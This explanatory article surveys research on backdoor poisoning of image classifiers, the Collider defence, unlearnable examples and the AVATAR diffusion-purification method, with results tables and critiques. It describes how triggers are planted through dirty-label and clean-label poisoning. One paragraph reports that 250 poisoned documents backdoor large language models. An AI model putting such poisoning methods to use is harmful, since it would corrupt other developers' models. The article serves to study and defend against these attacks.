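# Christopher Leckie's research on backdoor data and unlearnable examples

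## Two ways of poisoning training data

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of training data to change what a machine-learning model learns from it. An attacker can poison data to plant a hidden weakness in someone else's model. People who share photographs can also poison them in self-defence, so that a model trained on them learns nothing useful. Christopher Leckie, Sarah Erfani and Hadi Dolatabadi have studied both practices in image classifiers, the programs that sort pictures into classes. Leckie is a professor and Erfani an associate professor in the School of Computing and Information Systems at the University of Melbourne, according to the university's pages *Prof Christopher Leckie* and *Sarah Erfani*. Dolatabadi, the first author of their joint papers on the subject, did a doctorate under both from 2019 to 2023 and, as Dolatabadi (2026) notes on a personal website, now works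 at Pluralis Research in Melbourne.

Three papers by Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie deal with poisoned data. In *COLLIDER* (2022), they tried to train a reliable classifier on data containing hidden backdoors. *The Devil's Advocate* (2023) presents AVATAR, which uses a diffusion model (a generative model that turns noise into images) to remove the protective noise from "unlearnable" pictures. In *Be Persistent* (2024), they looked for the traces that such pictures leave in a trained network.

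Leckie had worked on poisoning before, supervising Weerasinghe's doctoral thesis, *Novel Defenses Against Data Poisoning in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2019), with Tansu Alpcan and Erfani. Weerasinghe developed defences for simpler models such as support vector machines and regression. One defence projected the training data into fewer dimensions, in directions chosen to reduce the effect of the attacker's changes. Another estimated the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) at each sample, which is how many dimensions the data seem to occupy around it, and gave suspicious samples less weight in training. Collider later applied LID to neural networks. In the preface, Weerasinghe claims the theory, algorithms and experiments and credits the supervisors with technical comments, guidance and discussion of results, so the thesis is better evidence of Leckie's long involvement in the subject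 than of any method Leckie devised.

### How a backdoor gets in

An image classifier is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers train it on labeled pictures. CIFAR-10, the standard test bed in this field, has 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes, such as "bird", "frog" and "airplane". For each picture, the classifier outputs one score per class, and the highest score is its answer. A loss function turns the scores and the label into a single number, which is large when the label gets a low score. The training software then computes the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to each parameter would raise the loss, and moves every parameter slightly in the opposite direction. It repeats this on small random batches until the loss stops falling. Nothing in this procedure specifies which part of a picture the classifier should use,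 so it can learn any pattern that lowers the loss.

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed how an attacker can exploit that freedom. For example, an attacker who wants to control the answer "airplane" can paste a small checkerboard patch onto some pictures of frogs, trucks and ships, relabel them all "airplane" and slip them into the training data. These pictures have little in common except the patch, so the easiest way to lower the loss on them is to link the patch to the label. The network learns the rest of the data, which carry no patch, in the usual way. It ends up with a backdoor, a learned rule that produces the attacker's answer whenever the trigger (here, the patch) is present and has no effect otherwise.

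Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate is the share of test images from other classes that the model assigns to the target class once they carry the trigger. For Collider, Dolatabadi and colleagues ran this checkerboard set-up on CIFAR-10 with an injection rate of 10%, so they poisoned a tenth of the training images in the target class, "airplane", or roughly 1% of the whole dataset. Ordinary training gave a clean accuracy of 92.19% and an attack success rate of 99.98%. A developer who checked only clean accuracy would not notice the backdoor. Gu and colleagues had found the same pattern with road signs. A yellow sticky note on a stop sign reliably set off their backdoor, while accuracy on normal signs fell by less than one percentage point. In their scenario, the attacker trained the network and handed it over, whereas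 Collider assumes a weaker attacker who can alter only the data.

Researchers call the frog-to-airplane method dirty-label poisoning, and the false labels are its weak point. Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, hid 100 such pictures among 50,000 and computed the loss of every picture under a classifier trained on 1,024 trusted ones. They found about 20 of the poisoned pictures among the 300 or so with the highest loss, and a person could see at once that their labels were wrong.

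Clean-label poisoning avoids this by keeping every label true. Simply adding the trigger to pictures that already belong to the target class hardly works. When Tsipras and colleagues tried it, just one class exceeded 50% attack success, even at a poisoning rate of 25%. A network that can recognise an airplane from its shape can classify the picture without learning the trigger. They therefore made the pictures harder to classify before adding the trigger, either by blending them towards another class with a generative model or by adding a small perturbation that raised a separate classifier's loss. A person still sees an airplane, but the trigger is now easier for the network to learn than the shape. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) rates clean-label poisoning as far harder to detect, because checks for mismatched labels don't catch it.

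Backdoors are still a problem for current models, including language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Souly, Rando and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish when given a trigger phrase. For the largest model, those documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text.

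### Unlearnable examples

*Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma, Erfani and colleagues, 2021) uses poisoning to protect privacy. A typical user would be someone who posts a selfie but does not want a company to train a face-recognition system on it. The user wants models to learn nothing useful from the picture, but also wants it to look normal to friends. Before uploading it, the user adds a faint pattern of noise, called a protective perturbation. The noise is usually limited to 8/255, which means that no pixel value may change by more than 8 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. Based on earlier studies, Huang and colleagues assumed that people cannot see changes this small. The user gets only one attempt, because nobody can revise the noise in a picture that others have already downloaded.

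Finding the best noise is a nested optimisation problem, with one problem inside another. The inner problem belongs to the trainer, who picks the parameters that minimise the loss on the protected pictures. The outer one belongs to the owner, who picks the noise so that the resulting model does as badly as possible on normal pictures:

$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\ell(f_{\theta^*}(x),\,y)\big]\quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*=\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_i \ell(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i)$$

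Here $x_i$ is a training picture with label $y_i$, $\delta_i$ is the noise added to it, $\varepsilon$ is the size limit, $\ell$ is the loss, and $f_\theta$ is the classifier with parameters $\theta$. The average on the left is over normal pictures. Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a neural network, because testing one small change to the noise would mean following its effect through an entire training run. The published methods all replace it with a problem that takes less computation.

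Unlearnable examples reverse the roles in a backdoor attack, where the trainer is the victim, an honest developer who has taken in bad data. Here the person who poisons the data is seeking protection, and the trainer is the unwanted user. The technical literature still calls the protective noise an "availability attack" and any method that restores learning a "defence", which means a successful defence defeats somebody's privacy measure. AVATAR is such a defence, so Erfani has co-authored both an early form of the protection and a method for removing it. The poisoner need not be the person in the picture. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, suggest that social media companies could treat their users' pictures before publishing them, partly to protect privacy and partly to keep the commercial advantage of holding the data.

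Error-minimising noise (EMN), the method of Huang and colleagues, makes the pictures too easy for a network to learn much from. A picture whose loss is already near zero yields almost no gradient, so training on it changes almost nothing. Huang and colleagues alternated between briefly training a stand-in network and adjusting the noise on each picture, within the limit, to lower that network's loss. They stopped once its error rate fell below a threshold. ResNet-18, a common image network, reached a clean accuracy of 19.93% after training on CIFAR-10 pictures treated this way, compared with 94.77% after training on untreated ones and 10% for guessing. Using one noise pattern for a whole class cut accuracy further, to 16.42%, but Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, warn against sharing noise between pictures, since a single leak could let a trainer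 remove it from all of them.

Fowl and colleagues instead perturbed each picture to raise the loss of a frozen classifier trained on clean pictures, while keeping the true label. In the class-targeted version, which later papers call TAP (targeted adversarial poisoning), they pushed each class towards one chosen wrong class, so that a hen with ostrich-like noise still carried the label "hen". In their comparison, ResNet-18's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 pictures was 7.25% after training on the targeted poisons, 6.25% with the untargeted version, and 19.85% with EMN. They also ran a face-recognition test closer to real use, in which they altered only the pictures of the people to be protected. Accuracy on those people fell from 86% to 16% with EMN and to 8% with the targeted poisons.

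Fowl and colleagues tested whether models scored below guessing because the noise carries real features of the wrong class. They relabelled the poisoned pictures with that class, and models trained on them performed almost as well as models trained on clean pictures. A network trained on the original poisons thus learns that ostrich features mean "hen", and gets real ostriches wrong. Huang and colleagues had reported that this kind of loss-raising noise, made separately for each picture, did not prevent learning. The disagreement may arise because Huang and colleagues used 20 optimisation steps, while Fowl and colleagues used 250 and also allowed for the random crops and flips of ordinary training.

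Both kinds of noise were weak against adversarial training, a technique for making classifiers robust. At each step the trainer perturbs the pictures to raise the loss as far as a set radius allows, then trains on the perturbed versions. Fu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, explain why this breaks EMN. The noise keeps the loss low for the exact picture the owner released, but the trainer's perturbation raises it again, so the network can learn from the picture. To make their robust error-minimising noise (REMN), they search for noise that keeps the loss low even after a simulated trainer has perturbed the picture to raise it as much as possible. The owner's size limit has to be larger than the trainer's radius, because otherwise the trainer's perturbation could cancel the noise. Fu and colleagues also had to average over random transformations of each picture, since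 standard data augmentation undid their first version. In their tests, REMN still protected data at radii where EMN and TAP had stopped working.

### Shortcuts as the proposed common cause

EMN lowers a network's loss and TAP raises it, yet both prevent learning. To find what the methods had in common, Yu and colleagues gave each noise pattern the label of the picture it came from and fitted a linear classifier, one of the simplest kinds, to the noise alone. The labels were much easier to predict from the noise than from the clean pictures. The classifier reached 100% training accuracy on EMN and on class-targeted adversarial noise, and 91.5% on the untargeted kind, compared with 49.9% on the clean pictures.

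They then tested whether an easy cue is enough by itself, using noise made without the pictures or a network. They drew random points around the corners of a high-dimensional cube, gave all the points near a given corner the same label, and reshaped them into images. This linearly separable shortcut noise (SHR) worked about as well as optimised noise. It took seconds to produce for ImageNet, which has more than a million pictures, while recent methods had needed dozens of hours.

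The name comes from the wider idea of a shortcut, an easy but unintended cue that a model learns in place of the task. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses the standard example of a network that recognises cows on grass but fails when they are on a beach, because grass was enough to give the answer in the training pictures. Such shortcuts arise by accident and survive ordinary testing, since the test pictures show cows on grass too. Protective noise is a shortcut made on purpose. Clean test pictures lack it, so accuracy collapses as soon as the model is tested on them. A backdoor trigger is also an easy cue planted in the data, but only a few pictures carry it, so the network still has to learn the real task to classify the others.

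SHR is good evidence that an easy cue is enough to make data unlearnable. It is less certain that every working perturbation depends on such a cue, because Yu and colleagues examined four existing methods and a new one could work differently. The wrong-class features that Fowl and colleagues found fit the shortcut explanation, because if every hen in the training data carries traces of an ostrich, those traces are an easy cue for "hen". Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie adopted this explanation in *Be Persistent* and used unlearnable examples as one of their two main test cases.

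## Training on backdoored data with Collider

Only a few training pictures carry a backdoor trigger, so a developer who could find and leave out those pictures would remove the shortcut and keep almost all of the real data. Dolatabadi and colleagues designed Collider to do this while the network is training. Some earlier defences trained a network on the poisoned data, used it to pick out suspicious pictures, and then trained again on the rest. Some also needed a separate set of pictures known to be clean, and others trained many networks on different parts of the data and took a majority vote. Dolatabadi and colleagues aimed to train one network once, using only the poisoned data.

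Collider trains the network on a coreset, a subset chosen to represent the full dataset, and picks a new one at the start of every epoch (one pass through the training data). Mirzasoleiman, Cao and Leskovec used the basic selection rule in 2020 to train on data with wrong labels. Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie added a second criterion based on local intrinsic dimensionality (LID).

### Selecting pictures by their gradients

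The first criterion is the gradient of each picture's loss, which shows how training on that picture alone would change the network. Hong and colleagues had found that the gradients of poisoned pictures are larger than those of clean ones and point in different directions. Dolatabadi and colleagues saw the same on CIFAR-10 with the checkerboard trigger of BadNets. In an untrained network, the gradients of the poisoned pictures were scattered, and after three epochs they still tended to be larger.

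Computing every full gradient would require backpropagating through the whole network for the entire training set. Collider uses only the last-layer gradients, which take about as much computation as running the images through the network once. The distance between two last-layer gradients, suitably scaled and shifted, is an upper bound on the distance between the full gradients.

Within each class, Collider then looks for the subset $S$ of at most $k$ pictures that solves

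$$S^*=\arg\min_{|S|\le k}\ \sum_{i\in V}\ \min_{j\in S} d_{ij}$$

where $V$ is the set of all pictures in the class and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the gradients of pictures $i$ and $j$. Each picture adds to the total its distance from the nearest selected picture. A picture in the middle of a dense group is a good choice because it is close to many others.

Suppose a class has five pictures whose gradients lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the last one is poisoned. If $k$ is 1, the best choice is the picture at 2, which gives a total distance of 12, compared with 34 for the poisoned picture. If $k$ is 2, the best pairs include the poisoned picture and give a total of 4, compared with 9 for the best clean pair. The rule therefore favours central pictures when the subset is small but can include outliers when it is larger.

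Finding the best subset is NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently for thousands of pictures. Collider uses a greedy solver, which starts with an empty subset and repeatedly adds the picture that improves it most. To justify this, Dolatabadi and colleagues subtract every distance from a large constant, which turns the problem into maximising a total. That total has diminishing returns, meaning that adding a picture to a subset never raises the total more than adding it to a smaller part of that subset would. Greedy solvers work well on such problems but don't always find the best answer.

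### Adding local intrinsic dimensionality

Gradients are no longer reliable for identifying poisoned pictures after the first few epochs. With the standard classification loss, the gradient at the network's output is the difference between the predicted probabilities and the label, so it shrinks towards zero for any picture the network classifies confidently. Once a few poisoned pictures are in the coreset and the network has begun to learn the trigger, poisoned pictures produce small gradients too. In the BadNets experiment, the share of poisoned pictures that gradient-only selection filtered out rose at first and then suddenly fell.

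LID provides a second signal. In a space of $d$ dimensions, doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by $2^d$, so the number of data points inside grows faster when $d$ is larger. The estimator works backwards from the distances $r_1,\dots,r_m$ between a picture and its $m$ nearest neighbours:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x)=-\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ln\frac{r_i}{r_m}\right)^{-1}$$

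For example, if a picture has three neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4, dividing by the largest distance and taking logarithms gives −1.39, −0.69 and 0. The average is −0.69, so the LID is about 1.4. For a second picture with neighbours at distances 3, 3.5 and 4, the average is −0.14 and the LID is about 7.1. The second picture's neighbours all lie at nearly the same distance from it, as is typical in a space of many dimensions.

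Dolatabadi and colleagues expected poisoned pictures to resemble this second case because earlier studies had found high LID in adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a trained network). They reasoned that a trigger would likewise move a picture away from the clean ones. Their measurements on CIFAR-10 supported this. *Can We Mitigate Backdoor Attack Using Adversarial Detection Methods?* (2020) had proposed LID for detecting backdoored inputs, but compared each input with a set of normal samples. Collider has no such set. It measures distances between the outputs of the network being trained, finds neighbours within the same class in random batches, and averages each picture's LID over several epochs.

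The selection rule then becomes

$$S^*=\arg\min_{|S|\le k}\ \sum_{i\in V}\ \min_{j\in S}\big[d_{ij}+\lambda\,\mathrm{LID}(x_j)\big]$$

so a picture with a high LID is a worse choice even if its gradient is central. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.01 in every experiment. Collider adds this penalty only once accuracy on held-out pictures has levelled off, because before then the distances mean little. From that epoch on, it also permanently deletes the pictures with the highest average LID in each class, at a rate that leaves just enough for the coreset in the last epoch. In the BadNets experiment this came to just under 40 pictures per class per epoch. The network trains on the coreset for the rest of the epoch, and then the selection starts again.

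### Results

The main experiments used the small image network ResNet-32 and an injection rate of 10%. Dolatabadi and colleagues tested BadNets and the label-consistent attack of Turner, Tsipras and Mądry on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, they tested a third attack, which adds faint sinusoidal strips to pictures of the target class without changing their labels. Collider kept 30% of each class on CIFAR-10 and 40% on SVHN.

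They also tested four other defences. Spectral Signatures, Activation Clustering and SPECTRE all train a network on the poisoned data, remove the pictures whose features look suspicious and retrain. Activation Clustering finds those pictures by sorting the features into groups, and the other two look for statistical outliers. Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) is designed to erase the backdoor after training, using a copy of the network fine-tuned on clean pictures. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by attack success rate, both in percent and averaged over five runs with different random seeds.

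| Training method | BadNets | Label-consistent | Sinusoidal strips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 92.19 / 99.98 | 92.46 / 100 | 95.79 / 77.35 |
| Gradient-only coresets | 84.86 / 74.93 | 83.87 / 7.78 | 92.30 / 24.30 |
| Collider | 80.66 / 4.80 | 82.11 / 5.19 | 89.74 / 6.20 |
| Spectral Signatures | 92.05 / 1.18 | 92.24 / 0.53 | 95.38 / 77.30 |
| Activation Clustering | 91.78 / 99.87 | 91.59 / 75.44 | 95.45 / 77.43 |
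| SPECTRE | 91.28 / 98.17 | 91.78 / 0.51 | 95.41 / 8.51 |
| NAD | 72.19 / 3.55 | 70.18 / 3.44 | 92.41 / 6.99 |

Spectral Signatures beat Collider on both measures against the first two attacks, but did not work against the strips. SPECTRE missed BadNets almost completely, and Activation Clustering left attack success above 75% on all three attacks. Only Collider and NAD kept attack success below 7% on all three. This matters to a developer who doesn't know which attack to expect.

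Collider was also 8 to 12 percentage points more accurate than NAD on CIFAR-10, but this advantage may depend on the set-up. In *The Victim and The Beneficiary*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) later tested NAD against BadNets with a larger network and measured 88.83% clean accuracy and 1.83% attack success.

The benefit of adding LID depends on the attack. LID was decisive against BadNets, where gradient-only selection had a standard deviation of 34.6 points, so its success depended heavily on the random seed. LID made much less difference against WaNet, an attack that warps pictures slightly instead of adding a pattern. Dolatabadi and colleagues tested WaNet on CIFAR-10 at a reviewer's suggestion, with an injection rate of 40%. Attack success fell from 92.24% to 5.73% with gradients alone and to 4.29% with Collider. The gap between the two methods was smaller than the spread between runs.

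The hardest test used 12 classes of ImageNet, with larger photographs and again an injection rate of 40%. Collider reduced attack success from 49.36% to 19.11%, while using gradients alone reduced it to 37.63%. Clean accuracy fell from 91.43% to 85.15% with Collider. Nearly one in five triggered pictures were still classified as the attacker intended, so the claim on the poster by Dolatabadi and colleagues that Collider removes the effects of backdoors "almost entirely" does not hold for this dataset.

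Collider took 63 to 67 minutes per run, and Spectral Signatures, which trains twice, took 79 to 85. On average, Collider took 22% less time. The saving is well short of half because Collider also spends time selecting a new coreset in every epoch.

### The loss of accuracy

Dolatabadi and colleagues write in their conclusion that Collider reduces clean accuracy "slightly". Against BadNets, clean accuracy fell by 11.5 points, raising the share of clean pictures the network got wrong from 7.8% to 19.3%. The losses on the other attacks were between 6 and 10.4 points. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, found that most defences weaken the backdoor without a large drop in clean accuracy.

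Much of the loss probably comes from how much data Collider leaves out. Only about 500 of the CIFAR-10 pictures are poisoned, but Collider isn't given their class, so it drops 70% of every class. It therefore leaves out about 35,000 pictures in each epoch, at least 34,500 of them clean.

Keeping more data lets in more poison. When half of each class was kept and the LID estimate used 20 neighbours, the BadNets attack succeeded 67.01% of the time. Using 95 neighbours reduced this to 8.94%, with a clean accuracy of 86.49%. Compared with the version in the main table, clean accuracy was almost 6 points higher and attack success about 4 points higher, so some developers might prefer this setting.

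Dolatabadi and colleagues also tried to recover accuracy by reusing the left-out pictures without their labels. In this approach, called semi-supervised learning, the network predicts the missing labels and trains on its predictions. Clean accuracy rose to 84.67% on BadNets and 84.33% on the label-consistent attack, and attack success fell slightly on both. But on the strips, attack success rose from 6.20% to 31.17%.

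A likely reason is that the strip pictures belong to the target class and are easy to recognise, so the network guesses their labels correctly and links the strips to the target class again. Label-consistent pictures also have true labels, but the attacker has made them hard to classify, so the network is less likely to guess the target class.

### What the defender has to know

The poster also states that Collider needs no clean validation set. The selection rule doesn't use one, but in their experiments Dolatabadi and colleagues held out 4% of the training data (20% for ImageNet) as a clean set and used it to choose between models. Defences that openly require clean data use a similar share, around 5% of the training data according to *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025). Collider might work without clean data, since a few poisoned pictures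 in the held-out set would hardly change the measured accuracy, but Dolatabadi and colleagues did not report testing this. Removing the need for clean data is still a useful goal, because recent detectors such as *SCR* (2026) assume a small set of clean, labeled samples.

Some settings also differed by attack. The LID penalty started at epoch 30 for BadNets and the strips and at epoch 50 for the label-consistent and ImageNet attacks. A developer facing an unknown attack would have to use the accuracy curve to decide when to start the penalty, and the paper doesn't show how much a wrong choice would hurt the results.

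Collider also gets weaker as the injection rate rises. Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that it should ideally cope with an injection rate of 70%, since it keeps 30% of each class, and they blame the greedy solver for the shortfall. But a perfect solver might not help much, because the rule selects pictures that represent the whole class, and when most of the class is poisoned, the most representative pictures may be poisoned too.

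### Is LID a reliable sign of poisoning?

Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie did not test an attack designed to evade the LID criterion. An attacker who knows the defence could try to give poisoned pictures features close to those of clean ones. Zhu and colleagues cite two attacks from 2022 that do something similar. The problem may also show in Collider's own measurements, where the gap in LID between clean and poisoned pictures was narrower for the label-consistent attack, which used fainter triggers.

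Later work by Erfani casts more doubt on LID. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) tests detectors that look for poisoned pictures in the training data of CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions. It scores each detector by the probability that it ranks a poisoned picture above a clean one, so guessing scores 50%. LID scored between 12.9% and 99.3%, depending on the trigger and the network, and was below 50% in 6 of 20 tests. In those six tests, poisoned pictures tended to have a lower LID than clean ones, the opposite of what Collider assumes. A simpler measure, the distance to a picture's $k$-th nearest neighbour, scored at least 69% in every test.

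This may happen because LID depends only on the ratios between distances. If a poisoned picture has two poisoned neighbours at distance 1 and a clean one at distance 40, its LID is about 0.4, even though it is far from all the clean data. CLIP differs from Collider's setting in important ways, since it has no class labels and the attackers poisoned at most 0.1% of the data. These results therefore don't refute Collider's measurements on CIFAR-10, but they make it risky to assume LID would work on other kinds of data or models.

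### Later defences

Several later methods also train on poisoned data without a separate clean set, and their reported losses of accuracy are much smaller. All the figures here are for ResNet-18, a larger network than Collider's, trained on CIFAR-10.

Zhu and colleagues train two networks. One learns mainly from suspicious pictures, so it becomes good at recognising the trigger, and the other learns from the pictures the first is unsure about. Across seven attacks, clean accuracy stayed around 94% and attack success never exceeded 1.13%, with 0.17% on the sinusoidal strips.

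*Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-Time Backdoor Defense* (Chen, Wu and Zhou, 2024) looks for the parts of the network that respond most differently to suspected poisoned and clean pictures, and refines the split between the two groups over eight rounds. It reports an average clean accuracy of 94.5% and attack success rate of 0.43%.

HARVEY, which Zhao and Wressnegger (2025) present in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, trains a network to learn the backdoor as strongly as possible. Pictures that are very easy for this network are probably poisoned, so HARVEY removes them and trains a new network on the rest. Across six attacks, average clean accuracy was 93.56%, compared with 93.73% without a defence, and average attack success was 0.85%. Against BadNets, HARVEY discarded only about 4,000 of the 45,000 clean pictures. However, it requires more than one training run, and took 0.95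 hours compared with 0.52 for ordinary training. In a test against an attacker who knows the method and fills the data with copies of one clean picture as a decoy, attack success stayed below 3%.

None of these three papers tested Collider, so there is no direct comparison. Their experiments also typically used more poison, 5% to 10% of the dataset compared with about 1% in Collider's main experiments. But each method can be compared with ordinary training on the same data. By that measure, HARVEY lost 0.2 points of accuracy on average, and Collider lost 10 to 12 points on the same dataset.

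The later methods also start from a different observation, that networks learn poisoned pictures faster than clean ones, which gives the poisoned pictures a low loss and small gradients early in training. Collider starts from the finding that poisoned pictures have larger gradients. Both could be true, because a network that sees the trigger in 10% of its data should learn it sooner than one that sees it in 1%.

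Zhao and Wressnegger (2026), in *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, also use coresets. They present backdoor defence as coreset selection and call this interpretation new, although Collider had done the same four years earlier, and their conference slides omit Collider from a list of training-time defences. Their method keeps the pictures for which the network's predictions stay uncertain over many epochs, since its predictions for poisoned pictures quickly become certain. They warn against selecting pictures to cover the whole dataset geometrically, because full coverage is likely to include the poisoned ones. Their example is a rule that minimises the largest distance to a selected picture, which favours outliers more than Collider's sum of distances does. The five-picture example above shows that a sum can have the same problem once the subset is large enough.

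## Removing protective noise with a diffusion model

Collider can't help a trainer if the owners have turned every picture into an unlearnable example, because leaving out the altered pictures leaves nothing to train on. The trainer has to remove the noise instead. Dolatabadi and colleagues designed AVATAR to do this with a diffusion model.

In a typical scenario, a company scrapes protected photographs from the web to train a classifier. It doesn't have the originals, but it has a diffusion model trained on other images. It passes each scraped photograph through this model once, keeps the labels, and trains an ordinary classifier on the results.

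AVATAR builds on a method for protecting classifiers that are already in use. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) cleaned each picture with a diffusion model before classifying it. On attacked CIFAR-10 pictures, this improved accuracy by up to 5.44 percentage points over the best adversarial training methods of the time. Dolatabadi and colleagues apply the same kind of purification to training data.

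### Adding noise and taking it away

Ho, Jain and Abbeel, in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020), set out the standard form of diffusion model. To train one, developers take a clean picture $x_0$, choose a step $t$ at random, usually between 1 and 1,000, and mix the picture with random noise:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise, drawn separately for every pixel value with a standard deviation of 1. $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last, so noise gradually replaces the picture. A neural network estimates $\epsilon$ from $x_t$ and $t$, and training reduces the squared error of that estimate. The trained model can generate a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little of the estimated noise at each step.

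AVATAR starts partway through this process. It takes a protected picture $x+\delta$, where $\delta$ is the protective perturbation, and adds the amount of noise that belongs to a chosen step $t^*$:

$$x_{t^*}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t^*}}\,(x+\delta)+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t^*}}\;\epsilon$$

It then runs the model backwards from $t^*$ to 0. In the standard form, each backward step is

$$x_{t-1}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}}\left(x_t-\frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right)+\sqrt{\beta_t}\,z$$

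where $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the noise, $\beta_t$ is the variance of the noise that belongs to step $t$, and $z$ is fresh random noise, which the model leaves out at the last step. The values of $\beta_t$ also determine $\bar\alpha_t$, which is the product of $1-\beta_s$ over all steps $s$ up to $t$. With $t^*=100$, each picture needs 100 backward steps.

### How much noise is enough

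The standard linear schedule raises $\beta_t$ evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02 over 1,000 steps, according to *The Uncanny Valley* (2024), an analysis of diffusion models. Multiplying the values of $1-\beta_t$ for the first 100 steps gives $\bar\alpha_{100}\approx 0.897$. The picture therefore keeps about 95% of its contrast, and the added noise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.103}\approx 0.32$.

Diffusion models usually work with pixel values from −1 to 1. On that scale, the usual protective limit of 8/255 becomes 16/255, or about 0.06. The added noise is therefore about five times the largest change the owner could make to any pixel.

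But the size of the noise only partly explains why purification works, because a weak pattern can still be detected when it is spread over many pixel values. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 of them (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). If the perturbation used the full limit at every value, someone who had the original picture and the exact pattern could compare them with the noisy picture, average over all the values, and detect the pattern at about ten standard deviations.

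The diffusion model learned from clean pictures, where patterns like the protective perturbation rarely occur, so it tends to remove the perturbation along with the rest of the noise. A model trained on protected pictures could instead learn their patterns as a normal feature of images and put them back.

The choice of $t^*$ is a compromise, as the linear schedule shows:

| Step $t^*$ | Contrast the picture keeps | Standard deviation of added noise |
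|---|---|---|
| 10 | nearly 100% | 0.04 |
| 100 | 95% | 0.32 |
| 500 | 28% | 0.96 |

At step 10, the added noise is smaller than the largest protective changes, so much of the protective pattern is likely to survive. At step 500, the noise hides most of the picture, so the model has to generate the missing content. It could turn a scraped image of a frog into a bird that is still labeled "frog".

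Nie and colleagues analysed both sides of this compromise. They proved that adding noise in this way steadily brings the distribution of attacked pictures closer to that of clean ones, which favours a large $t^*$. They also proved a limit on how far the purified picture $\hat x$ can end up from the clean original $x$. With high probability,

$$\|\hat x-x\|\le\|\delta\|+\sqrt{e^{2\gamma}-1}\;C+\gamma\,C_s$$

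where $\gamma$ grows with $t^*$, $C$ depends mainly on the number of pixel values, and $C_s$ limits the size of the model's corrections. The last two terms grow with $t^*$, which favours a small value.

This limit is too loose to guarantee that purification helps. For a CIFAR-10 picture at step 100, the second term alone is more than 26, while the protective perturbation has a length of at most 3.5. The purified picture could therefore be much further from the original than the protected one was and still be within the limit. Dolatabadi and colleagues prove their own result relating the amount of noise needed to the size of the perturbation, but the evidence that classifiers can learn from the purified pictures comes from their experiments.

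### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100

Dolatabadi and colleagues tested AVATAR on seven protection methods, including error-minimising noise (EMN), targeted adversarial poisoning (TAP), robust error-minimising noise (REMN) and linearly separable shortcut noise (SHR). Ordinary training on protected CIFAR-10 pictures gave 8% to 25% accuracy on clean test pictures, depending on the method. Purifying the training pictures with AVATAR raised this to between 86% and 92%, compared with 94.5% for training on unprotected pictures. Classifiers trained on the purified pictures still made roughly 1.5 to 2.5 times as many errors as one trained on the originals.

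Purification itself also lowers accuracy. When Dolatabadi and colleagues trained on purified clean pictures, accuracy was 90.16%, 4.3 points lower than without purification. Some of the protected datasets did at least as well after purification. Much of the remaining gap to 94.5% therefore seems to come from picture detail that the diffusion model changes or removes, rather than from protective noise it leaves behind.

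This loss matters to a company that can't tell which of its pictures are protected. If it purifies everything, it loses some accuracy on the normal ones. That loss is worth accepting if most of the data are unlearnable, but not if only a few pictures are.

AVATAR worked less well on ImageNet-100, a set of larger photographs in 100 classes. CIFAR-10 pictures are 32 pixels wide, far smaller than the photographs people post online, so the CIFAR-10 results may overstate how well AVATAR would work on scraped photographs.

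### Compression, grayscale and adversarial training

A trainer can also try much simpler ways of removing the noise, such as JPEG compression. JPEG divides a picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of smooth and rapidly varying patterns. It stores the rapidly varying patterns coarsely or drops them, because people hardly notice the difference. This also removes some of the protective noise that varies from pixel to pixel.

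Converting pictures to grayscale removes noise that is mainly in the colours. A common formula for the grey value adds 29.9% of the red value, 58.7% of the green and 11.4% of the blue. If the owner has raised red and blue by 8 brightness steps and lowered green by 8, the grey value changes by only about 1.4 steps, whereas raising all three by 8 changes it by the full 8.

Dolatabadi and colleagues compared AVATAR with both techniques. AVATAR was stronger across the range of protections, except on EMN, where grayscale beat it. This suggests that much of EMN's effect depends on colour. It also fits a weakness that Nie and colleagues acknowledge in their own method, the sensitivity of diffusion models to colour. A trainer who suspects EMN could therefore do better with grayscale conversion, which takes almost no computation.

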